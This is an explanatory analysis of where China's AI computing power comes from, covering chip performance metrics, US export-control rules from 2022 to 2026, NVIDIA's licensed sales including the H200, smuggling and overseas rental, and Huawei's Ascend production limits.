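# Where China's AI computing power comes from: legal imports, domestic chips, smuggling and overseas rental

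## What counts as AI computing power, and how US rules limit it

Since October 2022, US export controls have been meant to deny Chinese companies the most capable AI chips. These companies get the computing power to build and run large AI models from several sources. The US chip designers NVIDIA and AMD sold them some chips legally, and smugglers bring in more. Others are Chinese designs, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, though many Ascends contain silicon that a Taiwanese factory made for buyers who hid whom they were buying for. Chinese firms also remotely rent chips from companies that own data centres in Southeast Asia, the United States and elsewhere. By early December 2026, two of these routes had just narrowed: NVIDIA had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, and the United States had restricted remote access.

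"Compute", the field's term for all of this, is not quite a single quantity. A chip that is good for training a model can be a poor buy for running it, and the usual units of measurement capture only one of the differences between chips.

### What is in an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed mainly to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. A neural network consists largely of stored numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, and using the network means repeatedly multiplying them by incoming data. The circuits that do this sit on a die, a piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer.

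In most advanced AI chips, the main die gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the main die. Packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the main die and the HBM stacks into one unit. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022 and still the standard point of comparison, has one main die and five HBM stacks. The newer H200 has the same die and six stacks of a better kind of HBM, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

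Large models also need many chips working at once, and slow links between chips leave them idle some of the time, waiting for data. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that NVLink, NVIDIA's own link technology, moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, while PCIe 4.0, a common general-purpose standard, moves 64.

Training, the process of creating a model, depends most on how fast chips do arithmetic. The developer feeds the model large batches of text, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters. A chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many multiplications before it needs the next one. Fast links between chips matter almost as much, because thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange results.

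Inference, which is running the finished model for users, can instead be limited by how fast the chip reads memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If the model uses all of its parameters, then to produce one token (a word or a piece of one), the chip must read each parameter once and do about two operations with it. An H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes a second, so it can produce roughly 47 tokens a second. That takes about 6.6 trillion operations a second, while the chip's peak at this number size is nearly 2,000 trillion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

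Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the die, usually limits inference, although the initial reading of a long prompt also requires a lot of arithmetic. Operators offset much of the bandwidth limit by serving many users in one pass through the parameters.

### Two units: TPP and the H100-equivalent

US regulators measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. The formula is

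TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Halving the size of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so the product tends to stay put. Where it doesn't, the highest value counts.

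Analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e) to add up different chips. The research group Epoch AI defines it in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of estimated shipments, as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of the H100, multiplied by the number of chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, uses the same method in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, its attempt to count every chip China has access to.

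Two lines from that count show the conversion at work. The H20 is a chip that NVIDIA weakened so that it could sell it in China, and its 8-bit arithmetic runs at about 0.15 of the H100's rate. ChinaTalk has Chinese buyers taking 1,495,352 of them:

1,495,352 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e

Huawei's Ascend 910C runs at about 0.77 of the H100's rate, and ChinaTalk counts 650,000:

650,000 × 0.77 ≈ 499,000 H100e

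So China got more than twice as many H20s as 910Cs, and in H100-equivalents they come to less than half as much. (Nobody knows the H20 count to the last chip. Such figures come from Epoch AI, which often leaves its estimates unrounded because they add up slightly better that way.)

The table compares the main chips using specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected. TPP here is 16 times the 16-bit speed, and the last column shows each chip's 16-bit speed divided by the H100's.

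| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP at 16 bits | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Arithmetic relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 1,500 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 3,300 | 1.00 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B (2022) | 376 | 6,016 | 1,600 | 0.38 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 | 12,032 | 3,200 | 0.76 |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.28 |
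| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 2.53 |

### Where the H100-equivalent misleads

This unit is least accurate for the H20. NVIDIA cut the chip's arithmetic speed but gave it generous memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that it is arguably better than a full H100 for serving a model to users. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a chip with the H100's memory bandwidth and 15% of its arithmetic speed would still produce 47 tokens a second, because memory bandwidth sets the limit. The 224,000 figure is therefore roughly accurate for a company that wants to train a large model, but the same H20s could be worth several times as much to one that wants to run a chatbot.

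The H200 has a milder version of the same problem. It counts as one H100 because it has the same die, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes a second, about 45% more than the H100's, according to IFP's comparison with the 910C. Epoch AI has since built a separate Inference Performance Index that includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* listing of November 2026 reports that, on this index, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

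Sources convert newer chips into H100 equivalents at different rates. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, while the 16-bit figures in the table give 2.3. The gap grows much larger when 4-bit arithmetic is counted, because NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, supports it and the H100's generation cannot go below 8-bit. On 8-bit arithmetic, a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s. IFP puts the B300's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, so it equals about 7.6 H100s if each chip uses the smallest numbers it can handle. TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length, gives about 3.8.

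Which of these is right depends on how developers use the chip. In December 2025, IFP saw no sign that leading companies were training large models in a way that benefited from 4-bit arithmetic, and it mostly used 8-bit figures. Epoch AI also varies its method. It ignores bit length when calculating H100e but multiplies by it when calculating performance per dollar. A reader comparing two totals for smuggled Blackwell chips should check the conversion rates before concluding that the sources disagree about the number of chips.

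Even the on-paper specifications of Huawei's chips are uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found published 16-bit speeds for the 910B from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, depending on the variant. It found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so it assumes twice the 16-bit speed. The 0.77 above therefore depends on an assumption, though a reasonable one. The chips may also perform below their specifications in practice. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

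Finally, these totals count delivered chips. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out, and a delivered chip may sit uninstalled for months. H100e is still the best common unit available, and it works reasonably well for comparing training capacity across chips of similar age, but it works badly for any comparison that depends on the H20.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

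The first broad controls came in October 2022, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a new category of controlled goods for high-performance chips. Exporting such a chip to China, sending it on there from a third country or transferring it within China now required a licence, and BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

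The rule covered a chip only if both its arithmetic and its links to other chips were fast enough. NVIDIA kept the arithmetic speed the same, slowed the links, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800 for about a year.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023), BIS removed link speed from the test, kept the old arithmetic threshold, a TPP of 4,800, and added a measure called performance density. The A100, at 4,992, is just above the threshold. Performance density is TPP divided by the die's area in square millimetres, and it is meant to stop buyers from using many small chips in place of a few big ones.

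Suppose a designer splits a chip of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,800 into two chips of 400 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 2,400. Both are below the 4,800 threshold, but the 2023 rule still covers them. It also applies to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and each of these chips has a density of 6.0.

BIS also set a lower tier for data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. A chip with a TPP under 2,400 and a density under 3.2 fell into neither tier. The H20, at 0.15 of an H100, has a TPP of roughly 2,370. Like the H100-equivalent, the rule did not take memory bandwidth into account, and NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit within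 its limits.

(The two-tier structure also explains some stray numbers in the literature. IFP describes the H100 and H200 as almost ten times over the control threshold. That is true of the 1,600 line. Against the 4,800 line they are a little over three times too fast.)

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many other countries. BIS had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. It regarded the added countries as risks for diversion, which means sending a controlled chip somewhere other than its declared destination. Most buyers in those countries could expect approval, but not companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Those companies now needed a licence for controlled chips delivered anywhere in the world.

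The controls also covered chips made outside the United States if their production depended on US technology. BIS gave the factories that make such chips a warning sign to look for: an order from a customer headquartered in China for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A factory that receives such an order should find out whether it needs a licence before it ships, but this guidance only works if the factory knows who the customer is.

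All these provisions governed where a chip went and who received it, but not who used it afterwards. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company needed a licence to get H100s for its own building in Malaysia, but a company without a Chinese parent could put the same chips in the same building and rent them to that Chinese company. BIS was aware of the problem, but its only response in the 2023 rule was to ask cloud providers and the public for comments on what to do about customers who train powerful models on rented chips. Later rules changed some of this, with a special arrangement for the H200 in January 2026 and restrictions on remote access in November.

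### Owning chips and renting them

Owned compute, in what follows, means chips that a Chinese company possesses, whether or not it came by them lawfully. There are four ways to get them:

- buy them legally from a US firm;
- buy chips that Huawei or another Chinese company designed and had made in China;
- buy Ascend chips whose dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, through front companies that placed the orders on Huawei's behalf;
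- buy smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk counts all Ascend chips as "homegrown", which is reasonable for estimating how many chips China has. It is less helpful for judging how many China can make, because Huawei built some of them from a stock of Taiwanese dies that it could not replenish at home.

Remote access means using, over a network, chips that another company owns, usually in a data centre outside China. Whether chips count towards China's stock depends on who owns them. If a Beijing start-up rents H800s from a Chinese cloud company in Shanghai, those chips are owned compute and count once, under the cloud company's name. If the start-up rents B200s from an American or Malaysian operator in Johor, they are not part of China's stock, however heavily the start-up uses them. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, where it tracks the compute that AI developers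 use separately from what they own.

A company under export controls benefits considerably from owning chips rather than renting them. Nobody else can see what it uses the chips for, and no rental provider can end the contract under government pressure. Shipping rules also don't affect chips that have already arrived. IFP finds that recent generations of AI chips have been used to train leading models for about four years on average, so legally bought chips can remain useful long after the rule that allowed the purchase has ended.

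The chips a Chinese firm can own are mostly worse than those it can rent abroad. Legal imports were for years either old or deliberately weakened, and Huawei's chips are slower than NVIDIA's best. Smuggled chips can be first-rate, but ChinaTalk notes that NVIDIA would not service a large cluster of them if it broke down. A firm that rents abroad gets current hardware in a working data centre, with the manufacturer's support, and doesn't have to bring anything through customs. But it depends on the provider, which knows who its customer is and can be forced to disclose that or stop the service.

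ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers probably can't use chips rented abroad for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data between China and the foreign site. This argument seems weak, because the chips that have to exchange data quickly during training are in the same data centre, and it makes little difference if the engineer giving instructions is a few thousand kilometres away. A reader commenting on the article made much the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle, which sounds more plausible.

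Rented compute is also much harder to count, because rental contracts are private, while chips that cross a border legally appear in customs records and company accounts. When ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, none would say. Counting a rented chip toward China's total is also different from counting an owned one, since the same chip can go to an American customer the following month. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. That estimate counts chips by location, so China's share excludes the chips it rents abroad, which ChinaTalk's grand total includes.

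## NVIDIA's legal sales to China, from the A800 to the H200

Legal purchases leave better records than any other source of Chinese compute, because the sellers are public companies that report to investors quarterly. ChinaTalk estimates that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100e before the first H200 arrived, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. It is more confident in this figure than in its others. Nearly all of these chips came from NVIDIA.

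For several years, only the US government limited NVIDIA's chip sales to China. The Chinese government began limiting them too in 2025, and by November 2026 Chinese officials, rather than American ones, were keeping about 600,000 NVIDIA chips out of the mainland.

### Chips cut down to fit the rules

Until October 2022, NVIDIA and AMD could sell China the same chips they sold elsewhere. After that, they designed versions for China that stayed just inside US export limits. The table gives ChinaTalk's counts, rounded.

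| Chip | Estimated sales to China | H100e | What the designer cut for China | Sold freely until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 198,000 | 62,400 | nothing | October 2022 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 | nothing | October 2022 |
| NVIDIA A800 | 121,000 | 38,200 | link speed | October 2023 |
| NVIDIA H800 | 116,000 | 116,400 | link speed | October 2023 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 | arithmetic speed | April 2025 |
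| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 | arithmetic speed | April 2025 |

The A100 and MI250X counts are the least certain because both chips sold worldwide and ChinaTalk had to guess China's share. NVIDIA made its later chips in the table specifically for China, so their sales are easier to trace.

The H800 was the best of the cut-down chips for training models. It kept roughly the H100's arithmetic speed, and China got 116,000 of them in a year. NVIDIA later sold China about thirteen times as many H20s, but their total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, was less than twice that of the H800s.

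The MI308X figure is probably wrong. It treats each chip as 0.66 of an H100, which implies a TPP of about 10,500. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so AMD could not have sold such a chip without one. At a TPP of 4,800, the 32,500 chips would equal less than 10,000 H100e. Correcting this would lower the total by only 2% or 3%.

The H20 count matters much more, and it is roughly consistent with NVIDIA's accounts. The chip cost between $10,000 and $12,000, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*, a Reuters report from September 2025, so about 1.5 million would have cost $15 billion to $18 billion. NVIDIA's sales in China across all products were $17 billion in the year to January 2025, according to the Polish technology site Telepolis.pl's *Nvidia kończy dostawy Hopperów dla Chin*, and it sold another $4.6 billion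 of H20s in the weeks after that. Those combined sales are enough to cover 1.5 million H20s, with a few billion dollars left for gaming cards and other products.

### The H20 loses its market twice

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. NVIDIA had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about the first ten weeks of the quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion's worth before the quarter ended, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had agreed to buy.

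PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* reported in May 2025 that Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's chief financial officer, expected the company to lose about $8 billion more in sales in the following quarter. That would bring lost sales to $10.5 billion by the end of July, or roughly 900,000 to a million H20s, well over half the number China ever received.

The April restrictions set a memory bandwidth threshold of 1.4 terabytes a second, which closed the gap in the earlier rules that NVIDIA had designed the H20 to use. The H20's bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second. NVIDIA next tried the RTX 6000D, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation that uses ordinary graphics-card memory instead of HBM. Its bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the threshold.

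This made the RTX 6000D poor value for inference, the main thing Chinese companies wanted it for. With the earlier example of a model that fills 70 gigabytes, a chip with the H20's memory bandwidth can produce about 57 tokens a second for one user, while one with the RTX 6000D's bandwidth can produce about 20. At around $7,000, the RTX 6000D cost nearly twice as much per unit of bandwidth as the H20.

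The US government reversed its position on H20 sales to China in July 2025. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the reversal as a way to keep Chinese firms "addicted" to American technology. The government began reviewing licence applications at the end of the month and soon granted some, but NVIDIA had shipped nothing under those licences by late August, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

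Large H20 orders from China never came. NVIDIA (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China for the quarter to 27 July 2025. It did sell about $650 million of the chips outside China, although Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, had said in May that the company could neither sell nor repurpose its stock. H20 sales in the next quarter were about $50 million, according to a summary of the November earnings call published by VectorShift, a software company. In its annual report, NVIDIA put its total H20 revenue under the August 2025 licences at about $60 million. At the old price, that is 5,000 or 6,000 chips, well under 1% of what it had sold China before April.

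Beijing was one reason. Chinese officials had already issued guidance against the H20. In September 2025, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms to cancel their orders for the RTX 6000D. The Financial Times broke the story, which The Decoder summarises in *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Officials had concluded that Chinese processors now performed about as well, according to *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*, an article on the Lithuanian site Diena.lt. Chinese chipmakers hoped to triple their output in the coming year, and officials expected this to be enough for the whole country.

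The performance claim was fair for the chips it covered. On paper, Huawei's 910C has about five times the H20's arithmetic speed. Its memory bandwidth is 80% of the H20's and more than twice the RTX 6000D's. The supply forecast was much less accurate, since within about a year Chinese firms had ordered millions of a very similar NVIDIA card.

It is also unclear how many sales the September order stopped. Asia Financial reported that Alibaba and ByteDance preferred not to buy the RTX 6000D anyway. They were waiting for their H20s and hoping that Washington would approve the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip with up to six times the H20's performance at twice the price. Washington approved the H200 instead, and never approved a Blackwell data-centre chip for China.

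### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025, after a meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping, President Trump said NVIDIA could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of each sale. The H200 was the first NVIDIA data-centre chip since the A100 that China could legally buy in the version sold elsewhere. It has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed but is two generations behind NVIDIA's newest chips, the Rubin family.

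BIS turned the decision into a rule, which the government published on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions:

- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for use at home.
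- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, which include screening.
- A third party in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
- The chips pay a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

TSMC makes H200 chips in Taiwan, but those bound for China pass through the United States first. This route lets the US government collect its 25% legally, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which relays Reuters reporting from May 2026. Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips that had passed through US territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

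The 50% cap is generous. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that it would let China buy about 890,000 H200-equivalents. That is nearly twice as much computing power, measured in H100e, as China had legally bought in all previous years.

H200 sales were slow to start. In January 2026, Reuters reported that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips. NVIDIA received a licence for small amounts in February. By May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the retailer JD.com and the computer maker Lenovo, but NVIDIA had not delivered any chips. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Reuters attributed this to changes on the US side but could not say what they were.

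In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that the number of H200s shipped so far to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first sizeable deliveries followed, and by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times.

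In May, Reuters reported that each approved company could buy up to 75,000 chips. In August, the Financial Times put the limit at 100,000. BIS may have raised some allowances in between, or the licences may differ between companies. Ten buyers at 75,000 each would total 750,000 chips, which is within the CNAS estimate of the cap, but ten at 100,000 would total a million and exceed it. If the estimate and both reports are right, the higher limit probably applies to only some buyers.

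The difference hardly affects China's supply, because Beijing's own limit is far lower. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, decides case by case whether to approve a purchase. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and that the total might stay below 200,000. For inference, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first.

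Even this smaller number had not arrived by November. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. If all ten approved buyers had obtained that many, the total would be about 100,000, but "several" suggests fewer. More chips came in through intermediaries and indirect routes, in small quantities that Reuters' sources did not specify.

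### Whose chips are in Hong Kong?

The same report found about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong that did not yet have permission to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so these chips had more computing power than all the chips in the table above combined.

If Kessler was right in July that almost nothing had reached Hong Kong or the mainland, nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived in the next three and a half months. That timing fits with how Beijing handled the licences. In August, according to Tom's Hardware, regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run so many chips.

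NVIDIA's accounts suggest that most of these chips do not belong to Chinese companies. Kress told analysts on 17 November that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. Some outlets reported the whole sum as H200 sales, but NVIDIA did not break it down. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 each, which is too low for an H200, since even the much weaker H20 cost at least $10,000.

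Earlier quarters do not make up the difference:

- NVIDIA's annual report for the year to January 2026 records no H200 revenue at all.
- In the quarter to April 2026 there can have been little or none, since Reuters found in May that deliveries had not begun.
- In the quarter to 26 July, H200s for China made up less than 1% of $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. That means less than $890 million.

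So NVIDIA earned at most about $3.3 billion from licensed Hopper chips between January and late October. Even if none of that came from the chips that reached the mainland, it is only $5,500 for each chip in Hong Kong.

The sum looks much more like payment for the chips that were delivered. NVIDIA has not published its price for Chinese buyers, but an unofficial H200 server with eight chips cost roughly $300,000 in China in autumn 2025, or $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, $3.3 billion would buy 88,000 chips. Several companies with 10,000 each would account for a good part of that, and some of the remainder may be in Hong Kong.

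NVIDIA is the most likely owner of the rest. In August the Financial Times reported that the company was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may well be the same chips. NVIDIA's distributors and server makers could own some of them too. Chinese buyers may have paid deposits, but a company does not normally record a deposit as a sale until it hands over the goods.

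For the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) attributes $7.9 billion of revenue to direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. This figure could mislead as a measure of sales to China because, as the company warns, the final user and the delivery address may be elsewhere. It would include, for example, a Chinese computer maker's purchases of NVIDIA chips for products it sells in Europe. Licensed H200s made up at most a ninth of the $7.9 billion, and the filing's regional table does not show what the rest was for.

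China does not own most of the 600,000 chips, so it would be a mistake to include them in an estimate of its compute stock. China could get them quickly if Beijing allowed it and NVIDIA were still willing to sell.

### NVIDIA stops shipping

Kress, by then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said on the 17 November call that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She also said that NVIDIA's forecast included no such sales.

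The November forecast is less informative than it sounds, because NVIDIA (2026) had also told investors in August to assume no data-centre compute revenue from China, and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter the August forecast covered. Unlike in August, the company said in November that it had stopped those sales.

Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, but several explanations are plausible. BIS had announced its restrictions on remote access the day before. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licences, had resigned the previous week, and the board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also describes pressure from lawmakers of both US parties.

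The simplest reason for the halt may be that sending more chips was pointless. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the news site TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before the halt. The stock in Hong Kong was already enough to fill Beijing's reported quota three times.

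NVIDIA is also under little financial pressure to sell quickly. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter. In 2025 it was left with H20 chips made only for China, but data centres anywhere can use an H200, though at some point they will prefer to buy something newer.

It is unclear whether the halt also covers chips already in Hong Kong. If it does, the legal route for NVIDIA's data-centre chips is closed at both ends. Otherwise, Beijing could still let in hundreds of thousands of H200s at any time.

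### Three million workstation cards

With H200 sales stalled, Chinese companies turned to a much weaker product, NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards at about $11,400 each, according to an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The orders would total more than $35 billion, about twice NVIDIA's total revenue from China in the year to January 2025.

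The card is for workstations, which are powerful desktop computers for professionals. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, it has as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, and 84 gigabytes of graphics memory. A single card can therefore hold the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example. The companies mostly want it for inference, and NVIDIA did not design it to work in the large linked groups that training requires.

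Its performance is similar to that of the RTX 6000D. Chinese companies did not want that chip in September 2025, when they expected Washington to let them buy something better soon. A year later they no longer expected this, computing capacity was still scarce, and the price of the discontinued RTX 6000D had doubled in China.

NVIDIA had not delivered any of these cards commercially by early December 2026, but it told customers to expect samples that month and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. One of Reuters' sources said that partners might get 5% to 10% of what they had requested. For the three big companies, that would be between 150,000 and 300,000 cards, worth roughly $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion.

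NVIDIA's production plans explain part of the shortfall. Chinese orders total more than 6 million cards, and another source said that NVIDIA could make no more than 3 million in 2027 for the whole world. Three million would cover about half of the Chinese orders, so an allocation of 5% to 10% suggests that NVIDIA will make far fewer or send most of them elsewhere. It is expected to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin chips instead.

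The order total probably overstates what Chinese companies need. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order more than it needs, and a distributor and its customer may both count the same cards. Still, smaller firms are also trying to buy them. Tansun Technology, a financial software and AI computing company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, disclosed in October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 of the cards and warned investors that shortages and export controls might delay them.

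### The argument over selling to China

NVIDIA says that selling chips to China holds back Chinese chipmakers. In May 2025 Huang argued that China would have AI in any case, and that the question was whether its market would run on American technology. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said, as PC Gamer reported. On this view, each NVIDIA sale denies Huawei money it could spend on better chips. It also keeps Chinese engineers writing software for NVIDIA's products, which makes it harder for their employers to switch later. Lutnick put the same idea more bluntly in his remark about addiction, and Kessler defended the January rule by saying that H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

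NVIDIA had a lot of money at stake. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said that NVIDIA's share of it had fallen from 95% to zero. A spokesperson said in October 2026 that Chinese makers of workstation chips had seen unprecedented growth since the controls began in 2022. Their growth is weak evidence that the controls caused it, because demand for AI chips has risen sharply everywhere since 2022. NVIDIA's own data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, with hardly any contribution from China.

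Critics of the sales, including many members of Congress, respond that the chips themselves are what matters, because China's developers are short of computing power and more of it would lead to better models, some of which the Chinese military could use. IFP found that leading developers train on a generation of chips for about four years, so an H200 delivered in 2026 could still be in use in 2030, whatever the export rules are by then.

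Much of this dispute depends on what a Chinese company does when it can't buy an H200. If it buys a Huawei chip instead, H200 exports take business away from Huawei, which supports NVIDIA's argument. If Huawei has already sold every chip it can make, the company has to go without, rent computing power abroad or buy smuggled chips, and a legal H200 adds to China's total computing power.

The second case looks much closer to the truth in 2026. Companies ordered 6 million workstation cards, and the unofficial price of an H200 server tripled in a year. Neither would have happened if buyers had plenty of Chinese chips to choose from. Chinese chipmakers seem to be limited more by factory capacity than by demand, and while that lasts, NVIDIA's exports can do little to slow them.

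NVIDIA's argument is harder to dismiss over a longer period, and the best evidence for it is Beijing's behavior. China's government has kept NVIDIA's chips from leading Chinese companies that were desperate for them. Some of this may be fear of hidden vulnerabilities, but officials also say they want to reduce dependence on American technology, and they have made real sacrifices to do so. They evidently believe that a market full of NVIDIA chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers.

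The Chinese government's way of dividing the market is awkward for both sides in Washington, though. Beijing reportedly allows some H200s in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tells companies to use domestic chips for inference. China would get the imports that most help its AI models, and Huawei would keep the customers NVIDIA hoped to win. If this continues, selling H200s would do little to make China dependent on American chips, and even the reported quota of fewer than 200,000 chips could increase the H100e China had previously bought legally by as much as 40%. But the policy leaves Chinese companies short of chips for inference until Chinese factories can make enough of them.

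## Huawei's Ascend chips and the limits on making them in China

Chinese factories cannot yet replace the NVIDIA chips that Beijing keeps out. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out in China by late August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Three weeks later Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not make enough AI equipment even for China and so had no plans for large-scale expansion abroad (Reuters, via Boursorama, *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*).

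The shortage of Ascend chips is probably due more to a lack of memory than to a lack of dies. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the dies without the most advanced manufacturing machines, yet it can probably make several times as many as Huawei can find memory for.

### From wafer to working chip

Huawei has sold, or is about to sell, two generations of Ascend chips in large numbers. The older generation consists of the 910B and the 910C, which joins two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The newer generation is the 950, which supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers and has links that carry up to 2 terabytes a second (Sun, 2025).

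Chip factories build circuits in layers, using a lithography machine to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose 193-nanometre wavelength is too long to print the finest lines in one pass. SMIC therefore prints them in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

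This works well enough for what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips, a generation that TSMC first mass-produced in 2018, but it is slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

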